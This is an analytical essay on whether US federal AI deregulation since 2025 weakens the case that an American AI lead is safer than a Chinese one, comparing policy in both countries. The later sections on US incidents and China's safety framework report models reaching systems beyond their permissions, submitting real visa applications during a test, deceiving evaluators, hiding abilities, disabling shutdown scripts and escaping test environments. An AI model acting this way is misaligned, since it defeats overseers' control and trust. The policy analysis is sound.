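# Whether US deregulatory AI policy undercuts the claim that American AI leadership is safer

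## The claim that an American AI lead would be safer

Many American officials, AI executives and writers argue that the world will be safer if the United States, rather than China, leads in advanced AI. They use this argument to defend export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, and some also use it to oppose domestic rules that might slow American companies. Since January 2025, the federal government has withdrawn safety requirements for AI developers and tried to override state AI laws. Critics think these actions have removed much of the reason to trust an American lead.

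The competition is mostly over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used in training. The American lead is the time by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, and it is short. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, put it at several months or more in May 2026 and called such estimates uncertain. A year earlier, Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also put the gap in months and thought it had narrowed.

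### The argument in five steps

The argument is easier to test in pieces:

1. The United States has a lead over China.
2. The lead gives American developers and officials time to spare.
3. They spend that time on safety.
4. American institutions stop the winner from abusing the power that comes with winning.
5. China would do worse, both at spending time on safety and at restraining the winner.

A lead can make AI safer by giving the leading country extra time, but only if someone uses that time to work on safety. Whether the winner would show restraint is a separate question, since a country could test its systems carefully and then use them to spy on its own citizens. Few advocates spell out these conditions, and some don't need all of them. The extra time matters to someone who worries that AI might escape its developers' control, but not to someone who worries only about Chinese tyranny.

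### Who makes the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, covered all five steps in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power, comparing a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) with the technological edge of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, and the war killed 292 on its side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner doesn't think the American lead is secure, because China can build power plants faster than the United States and weak security at American labs makes their algorithms easy to steal. He argues that safety depends on the length of the lead. If it is two months, he expects the United States to race on with no margin for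 caution, while two years would let it spend some of the time making the systems safe.

Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese win would give a dictator robotic soldiers and police who never disobey. Coups and popular revolts would become impossible, and one party's rule could become permanent. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its errors. That is a good reason to prefer American institutions, provided they keep working. But he also writes that anyone with this much power would find it hard not to use it. His case is weakest on what would restrain an American government, where he offers little more than a hope that the wisdom of the Framers of the US constitution will hold.

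Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an optimistic version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he imagines democracies turning superiority in AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was more worried, including about democracies. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first and democracies with competitive AI second, ahead of both other undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies like his own. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might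 get around these safeguards. He thinks some of them are already eroding in some democracies.

Amodei still wants the US to lead. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if two countries are neck and neck at every stage, it is rational for both to keep pushing and nothing stops either of them, an argument that applies whatever the CCP is like. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei attaches conditions, though. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks for laws that make companies disclose information about their models' risks, and for narrower rules later if the evidence of danger gets stronger. In an essay of June 2026 he urged policymakers to deal with cyber risks now, and warned that biological risks and risks from AI acting on its own may follow soon. An American government that refused all these measures could still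 keep the CCP from winning, but it would not be using the lead to reduce AI's risks, which is the other half of his reason for wanting it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a narrower argument in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, reported at length in Ma (2024), *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. Altman says only two futures are possible. Either the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves. He asks for better security against theft, more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new ways of setting international norms. He says that keeping the technology's risks down requires the democratic side to win, but he doesn't explain how being ahead would make an American company more careful. GZERO Media's *What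 Sam Altman wants from Washington* says his article has an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman and Amodei both sell frontier models and would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check their premises against the views of people who would not gain.

Joe Biden's administration treated leadership and safety as one aim. Its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI set out a plan for the US to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Donald Trump talks mostly about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". This is dominance framing, which treats AI policy as a race in which the overriding aim is to stay ahead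 of China and everyone else. It differs from the claim that an American lead would be safer, because a person can want to win the race without believing that winning will make anyone safer. Someone whose overriding aim is to stay ahead also has no reason to give up any of the lead for safety.

Brundage and Werner read an early remark by Trump, about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", as awareness that people could lose control of it. They also cite the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that Republicans might focus on catastrophic risks better than Democrats, since the Biden administration tended to bundle AI policy with many social issues. Brundage and Werner were writing in April 2025, when any claim about how the Trump administration would handle these risks was mostly a guess.

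### Accidents and abuse of power

"Safer" can mean a lower risk of accidents or a lower risk of abuse of power, and advocates often switch between the two meanings. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm its developers and users did not intend, including loss of human control. Much of the technical work to prevent the worst accidents is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Abuse of power is the deliberate use of AI by a government, company or small group to dominate, repress or escape accountability. Alignment does not prevent such abuse and may make it worse, because a well-aligned system controlled by a tyrant does what the tyrant wants.

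The case of a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen fits neither definition well. Most precautions against it, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft, also prevent accidents, so it makes sense to group it with accident risk.

Amodei distinguishes "autonomy risks" from "misuse for seizing power". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that a future under the CCP might give most beings a reasonable life but miss the moral progress that a freer society could make, and it attributes this more to the Party's system of government than to "Chinese values". It treats whether a Chinese lead would make a loss of control more likely as a separate question. On that question, it cites the fact that most research on misaligned AI has historically come from the West,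 with some now emerging from China.

The two kinds of safety can also conflict. In a country with light regulation and a dozen competing AI companies, no single company or ministry would control enough of the best AI to dominate the rest, so power would stay spread out. But every company would be in a hurry and watching its costs. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that at his company, Anthropic, the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Nothing required companies to keep such filters, he wrote, and a competitor could save money by dropping them.

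A single state-run project in the same country would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it could stop for months to test a system. It would also put the country's most powerful AI under a handful of officials. The competing companies would probably cause more accidents and the state project more abuse, though neither is certain, because a secretive project can hide its mistakes and one company can pull far ahead of the others.

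Deregulation might raise the risk of accidents without changing the risk of abuse. It might even reduce the risk of abuse if the alternative were a licensing system that only the largest companies could satisfy. It would not reduce that risk if the government lifted rules from companies while expanding its own use of AI for surveillance.

Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect the first superintelligence to bring its owner overwhelming power also assume that the owner will be able to control it. If that assumption is wrong, it matters much less who builds it first, and the main remaining argument for an American lead is that it might allow more time for alignment.

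### What the claim compares

The claim is that harm is less likely if the United States leads in AI than if China does. Evidence that American officials or companies have become less careful is therefore not enough to refute it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic accident is 10% if the United States leads and 20% if China leads. If a rollback of American safety rules raised the 10% to 15%, the world would be more dangerous and the American advantage would be halved, but an American lead would still be safer. The ranking would reverse if the American risk rose above 20%, or if the Chinese risk fell below 15%, perhaps because Beijing tightened its own rules. Evidence about American policy alone can't show whether that has happened. The same test applies to abuse of power, where the starting gap may be quite different.

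Pursuing the lead can stop making sense well before an American lead becomes riskier than a Chinese one. Suppose the pursuit raises the chance that the United States ends up ahead from 60% to 80%, and that China leads otherwise. On the original numbers, this lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points; after the rollback, the reduction is 1 point. If hurrying adds more than 1 point to the risk, whoever wins, then after the rollback the pursuit makes everyone less safe.

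Rendall and colleagues think hurrying is dangerous. A country that races may lose to its rival anyway or set off a war, and both sides may cut back on safety until people lose control of AI altogether. They also doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the "entente" is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

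Much of this disagreement comes from comparing an American lead with different alternatives. Altman compares it with an authoritarian lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei do too, but when they discuss accidents they mostly compare it with a close race. Rendall and colleagues compare racing for the lead with American restraint and cooperation with China, which is roughly the third option that Altman rules out. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Brundage and Werner want both competition and a deal because they think Washington can delay but not prevent China's access to computing power. An American lead could easily be safer than a Chinese lead but more dangerous than an agreement that held.

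American deregulation most weakens the claim that an American lead would be safer than a close race. A lead would make accidents less likely than in a close race only if it gave the US spare time and the US used that time well.

### One administration or the institutions

The claim that an American lead would be safer usually rests on durable institutions such as elections, courts, a free press, and states that can pass their own laws, but much of the evidence since January 2025 concerns one administration. A president's withdrawal of safety rules shows that American policy can become less cautious. Judging whether the institutions can reverse that change requires other evidence, such as how courts, Congress and the states respond. A pattern that lasts through several presidencies is also better evidence about the claim than any single decision. Export controls on chips are an example, since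 Anthropic credits the last three administrations with them.

How much this distinction matters depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Aschenbrenner suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, could arrive around 2027. Anthropic expects "transformative" systems by 2028. If those dates are right, the Trump administration, whose term runs until January 2029, will make many of the important decisions, and a correction after the next presidential election could come too late. Rendall and colleagues cite a slower forecast, a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, although forecasts have moved considerably earlier since then. Americans will have voted in five more presidential elections by 2047, so on that timeline the record of one administration is much less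 informative than the record of the system that can replace it.

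## Federal AI safety policy since January 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, no federal statute required companies that train frontier models to test them for dangerous abilities or get permission before releasing them. The companies' main binding duty, reporting to the government, came from an executive order, which any president can revoke. Trump revoked it that day. His administration has since added a good deal of testing, auditing and investigation, most of it voluntary.

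### What Biden's order required

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a sufficiently large model had to tell the Commerce Department:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it was protecting the process from attack;
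- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were guarding them against theft;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

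A company could do all this and still release a dangerous model, because the order did not require models to pass any safety test and gave officials no power to stop a launch. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. The order did offer early warning. If red-team tests showed that a model could help someone design a pathogen, officials would hear of it from the developer and could press the company to wait or ask Congress to act.

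### The revocation and Order 14179

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

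All of these duties fall on federal agencies. Trump did not replace the reports, so a company could now train a model of any size with no general duty to tell the federal government.

### The renamed safety institute

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), remained in place after the order ended. Its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary from the start. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and Axios reported that month that NIST was preparing to lay off as many as 500 staff, though it is unclear how many of those cuts affected the institute.

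In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre's main work stayed much the same. It tests frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

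Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The evaluators can work in classified settings, bring in experts from other agencies and test again after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing testing agreements, though Meta had not. CAISI may well learn more about the models it tests than Biden's reports would have revealed, since those reports described the companies' own tests. But companies choose what to show CAISI, and it cannot delay a release.

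CAISI is also small. Its yearly budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo (*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, 2026), although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis, and its leadership depends on the White House. In spring 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, a former employer that was then in dispute with the government. By October the centre had been renamed again, with "super intelligence" replacing "AI", because Trump had ordered agencies to change the term.

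### The AI Action Plan

The administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies and binds no company. Much of it is deregulatory. It recommends that the White House ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, review investigations begun under Biden to make sure none unduly burdens AI innovation.

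The plan also contains a fair amount of safety policy:

- **Evaluation.** CAISI is to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers, and regulators are to explore using such tests when they apply existing law to AI.
- **Interpretability.** The Pentagon's research agency DARPA is to run a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces the outputs it does), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain a particular output, and treats this as an obstacle to using AI in defence.
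- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that receive federal research money are to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Biden's order had attached a similar condition to research funding.

The plan told NIST to help prepare responses to AI incidents, and NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants. It then published a road map, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, for updating its main guidance on incident response. The road map covers harm from a model's own unintended actions as well as attacks by outsiders. So the administration still addressed accident risk in 2025, but through research and guidance that developers were free to ignore.

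### Voluntary testing before release

The next big change came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Order 14409. He had called off the signing of an earlier version in May. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four stages:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking.
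2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

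The text provides for up to 30 days of government testing before a model is released to the trusted partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so the government could get much less time. Many summaries instead describe this as testing 30 days before public release. A model is "covered" only if it is good enough at hacking, so one that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to make a pathogen, or at evading its developers' control, would not qualify.

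Much of how the process works is secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Classifying the test questions makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, but the reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. The law firm A&O Shearman points out, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, that the order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to such a model could be worth a lot of money.

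Trump deliberately kept the scheme voluntary, and the order's section on testing does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a post in which the White House denied overseeing models, on the ground that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Even so, in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, the lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) called the order a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach.

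### A compulsory order ten days later

Order 14409 did not change the government's other powers, and the administration soon used export controls to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure it complied.

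The only detailed account is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which says the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After watching a demonstration, it concluded that the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It thought the directive was a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026).

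Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known something it did not share. Either way, federal officials took two leading models off the market in one evening. Neither Biden's order nor the one Trump issued ten days before the removal gave them that power.

### The White House Accord

By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models had reached systems they were not meant to touch. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

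1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

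Large companies usually check their finances this way, and the arrangement covers much more than the June order, including alignment. But the companies control most of it, since they write the standards, pick the auditors and appoint the directors. Delo notes that the Accord contains no duty to notify regulators and no deadlines for reporting incidents. An auditor who found something alarming would tell the board, and the public might never hear of it.

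Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories left open turning its terms into law later. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, when the models were far less powerful.

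Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to a set of dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for implementing their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. The White House announced no penalty for missing any of these dates.

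### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the government's personnel director Scott Kupor. Its first purpose, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

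The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to study the risks and recommend a federal role. At its first meeting it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) calls "model control and accountability". The study will therefore cover the biological and loss-of-control risks that the June order left out. The Force also set up a working group to implement the Accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

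The Super Intelligence Force's position on incident reporting has been confusing. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had sent visa applications to a real State Department website, the Force told developers that they must report such incidents immediately. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the Force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, and found no mention of monitoring or sanctions. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

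On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance that made incident reporting optional. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists notifying the government as the ninth of ten voluntary practices. The next day Clayton said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. A company that did not report an incident would displease some powerful people, but it is hard to name a federal rule it would have broken.

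The guidance itself is sensible. It covers "control incidents," in which an AI agent oversteps its limits without being told to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) highlights the advice that companies should expect agents to find and exploit gaps in containment, and should start a training run only after a risk assessment and once company leaders are satisfied. Biden's order had no instructions this specific about AI acting on its own.

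### The FTC investigation

The FTC has the clearest legal powers of any agency now looking at these companies. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others for unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The demands cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency reportedly also plans to question the companies' top executives. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

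A company that ignores such a demand can end up in court. For a first offence under the general ban on deceptive practices, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and seeks fines only if the company breaks it. The investigation could also give the Accord some force, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never has one might be deceiving its customers. But consumer law mostly deals with what a company has already told people and how they were harmed, so it is poorly suited to a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

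### The administration's reasons

Trump's June order credits the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Clayton says existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with AI's harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI with aviation, where the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". Ferguson worries that large companies will use safety as an excuse to seek rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

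Ferguson's worry is reasonable, but it supports careful rules as much as it supports having none. Clayton's comparison undermines his own argument, because an American manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner for passenger service until the government has certified it, and airlines did not become safe by policing themselves. Existing law also deals poorly with the worst accidents, since liability suits compensate victims only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

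### Whether "deregulatory" still describes the policy

The measures differ most in what happens to a company that says no.

| Measure | Who must act | Who checks | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers of very large models | Commerce Department | Possible prosecution |
| CAISI testing agreements | No one; five companies take part by choice | CAISI | Nothing |
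| Testing under the June 2026 order | No one; developers may join | NSA and other agencies | Nothing |
| Export-control directive, June 2026 | Anthropic | Federal government | Penalties under export law |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, by promise | Auditors they hire and their own boards | No penalty |
| Incident reporting | All developers, according to the Force | No one yet | No stated penalty |
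| FTC demands | OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC | Court order to comply |

Federal policy is still deregulatory in the sense of having fewer general rules. Trump revoked the only general duty in the table, and as of early December 2026 no federal rule required frontier developers to test a model, wait before releasing it or report that it had gone wrong. The administration has also tried to override state laws that require some of these things.

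The word "deregulatory" is misleading if it suggests that the government has stepped back. Federal testers had agreements with five companies by May 2026, up from two under Biden, and the FTC and the White House watch the industry much more closely than they did in 2025. Baker Botts describes the policy as generally deregulatory, with growing pressure from enforcement agencies. It might be more accurate to call the policy voluntary for the industry as a whole but compulsory for particular companies when officials decide to intervene.

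The direct loss of protection against AI accidents since January 2025 is smaller than critics often imply, because Biden's order only required companies to share information, and CAISI now gets some of that information voluntarily. The more serious problem is that federal requirements have not grown as the models have advanced. Federal policy lets companies decide almost entirely for themselves whether to use any of the American lead to improve safety.

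Governing case by case also makes power easier to abuse. A published rule applies to every company, and a court can check whether officials have followed it. A letter to one company that gives no reasons is much harder to challenge. A government that can take a company's product off the market this way can also threaten to do so to get other things it wants. There is no evidence that officials meant the June directive as a punishment, but three months earlier the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

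## Chinese AI safety rules and company practice

A company must test a chatbot and register it with the government before offering it to the Chinese public, and no US federal rule requires this of American companies. But the Chinese tests are mainly about politics, and the leading American developers publish much more than Chinese developers about whether their models are dangerous. The number of regulations is therefore a poor measure of which country is more careful.

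### What the binding rules require

China started regulating AI seriously in 2021, first with rules on recommendation algorithms and then with rules on deepfakes. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The most important is the 2023 rule on generative AI, which covers chatbots, image generators and similar services for the public. Together with a later rule on labels, it gives a developer four things to do:

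1. Vet the training data, screening out material that breaks China's rules on information.
2. Put thousands of questions to the model on "sensitive" political and social topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. At least 90% of its answers have to be "correct".
3. Register the model with the government before releasing it. Some companies waited months for a decision in the early days, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.
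4. Label what the model produces, both visibly and in the hidden data of the file.

Officials leave many of the details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. Sheehan thinks the system has become more reasonable with practice. When regulators first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, they barely understood the technology, and they have since spent years designing tests and reviewing the results. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during the same period.

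The newest binding rules deal with AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with four other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, compares them with an earlier draft. The rules cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", so tutoring bots and office assistants are exempt. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide. The final version requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which is much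 easier to do for millions of users.

Also in April, the industry ministry and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. This rule could in principle stop dangerous research early, which the 2023 rule can't do because it doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses only internally. But a company appoints its own committee or hires a service centre instead, and Concordia AI expected the rule's effect to depend on standards that had not yet been written.

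### Political control and accident risk

Sheehan describes the 2023 rule's main aim as keeping public AI models from producing content that violates China's information controls. A model could give the approved answer to every test question and still be able to hack into a bank. The rule protects the Party's control over information, but it protects people from accidental harm only in some cases, such as when testing identifies a model that discriminates.

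The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a standard on AI *anquan* can list forbidden political opinions alongside stolen data. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements have become more common in China's technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a fair description of the political tests but a poor one of the companion rules, which protect children and suicidal users from harm that developers did not intend.

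Chinese officials write about the worst AI accidents in more detail each year. In its first safety framework, in September 2024, the CAC acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. It warns that a model pursuing a goal might take system privileges without permission, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It also describes reported cases in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, or broke out of a test and into real systems to get a better score. The committee also worries that AI has begun to improve itself and may exceed people's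 ability to foresee and control it.

An American safety researcher could have written most of that list. But the same framework makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", and it isn't legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made the same point about the previous version, but suggested that it might show which standards and regulations were coming. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls the new framework a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to even though it isn't law. A Chinese company has more reason than an American one to act on such signals, since the same regulator decides whether it may release its next model.

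It is unclear how seriously China's leaders take AI safety. Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. DigiChina, a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy, identifies this in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* as his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, but says he may not have meant misaligned AI. An earlier report by a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

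Binding rules on the three dangers that most worry Western researchers are still thin:

- **Loss of control.** In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A duty to "improve" is hard to break. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, thinks would be the world's first.
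- **Cyberattack.** Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Chinese agencies had already published warnings in the spring about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. One came from the Ministry of State Security, whose "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" had more than a million views on a single social network, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* recounts. These are warnings, and no rule yet makes a developer measure how well its model can hack.
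- **Biological weapons.** China's white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out biology, according to Concordia AI. The regulator has since flagged biological risks, one of the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September 2026. The 2023 rule's tests were not designed to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

China requires a review before a model's public release, but the review mostly covers political content. In the United States, CAISI tests models for hacking and pathogen risks, but release doesn't require approval. China could probably add the missing tests faster than the United States could add a required review, because the Chinese regulator could do so by revising a technical standard, and companies already have to wait for its approval. That approval power also worries people who fear a Chinese lead, because officials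 can use it to block honest models as well as dangerous ones.

### What Chinese developers disclose

The broadest recent comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Max Tegmark, the critic of the "entente" strategy, co-founded the institute. The *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. It also gave the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they would not mark Chinese companies down merely for working under a different system.

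| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
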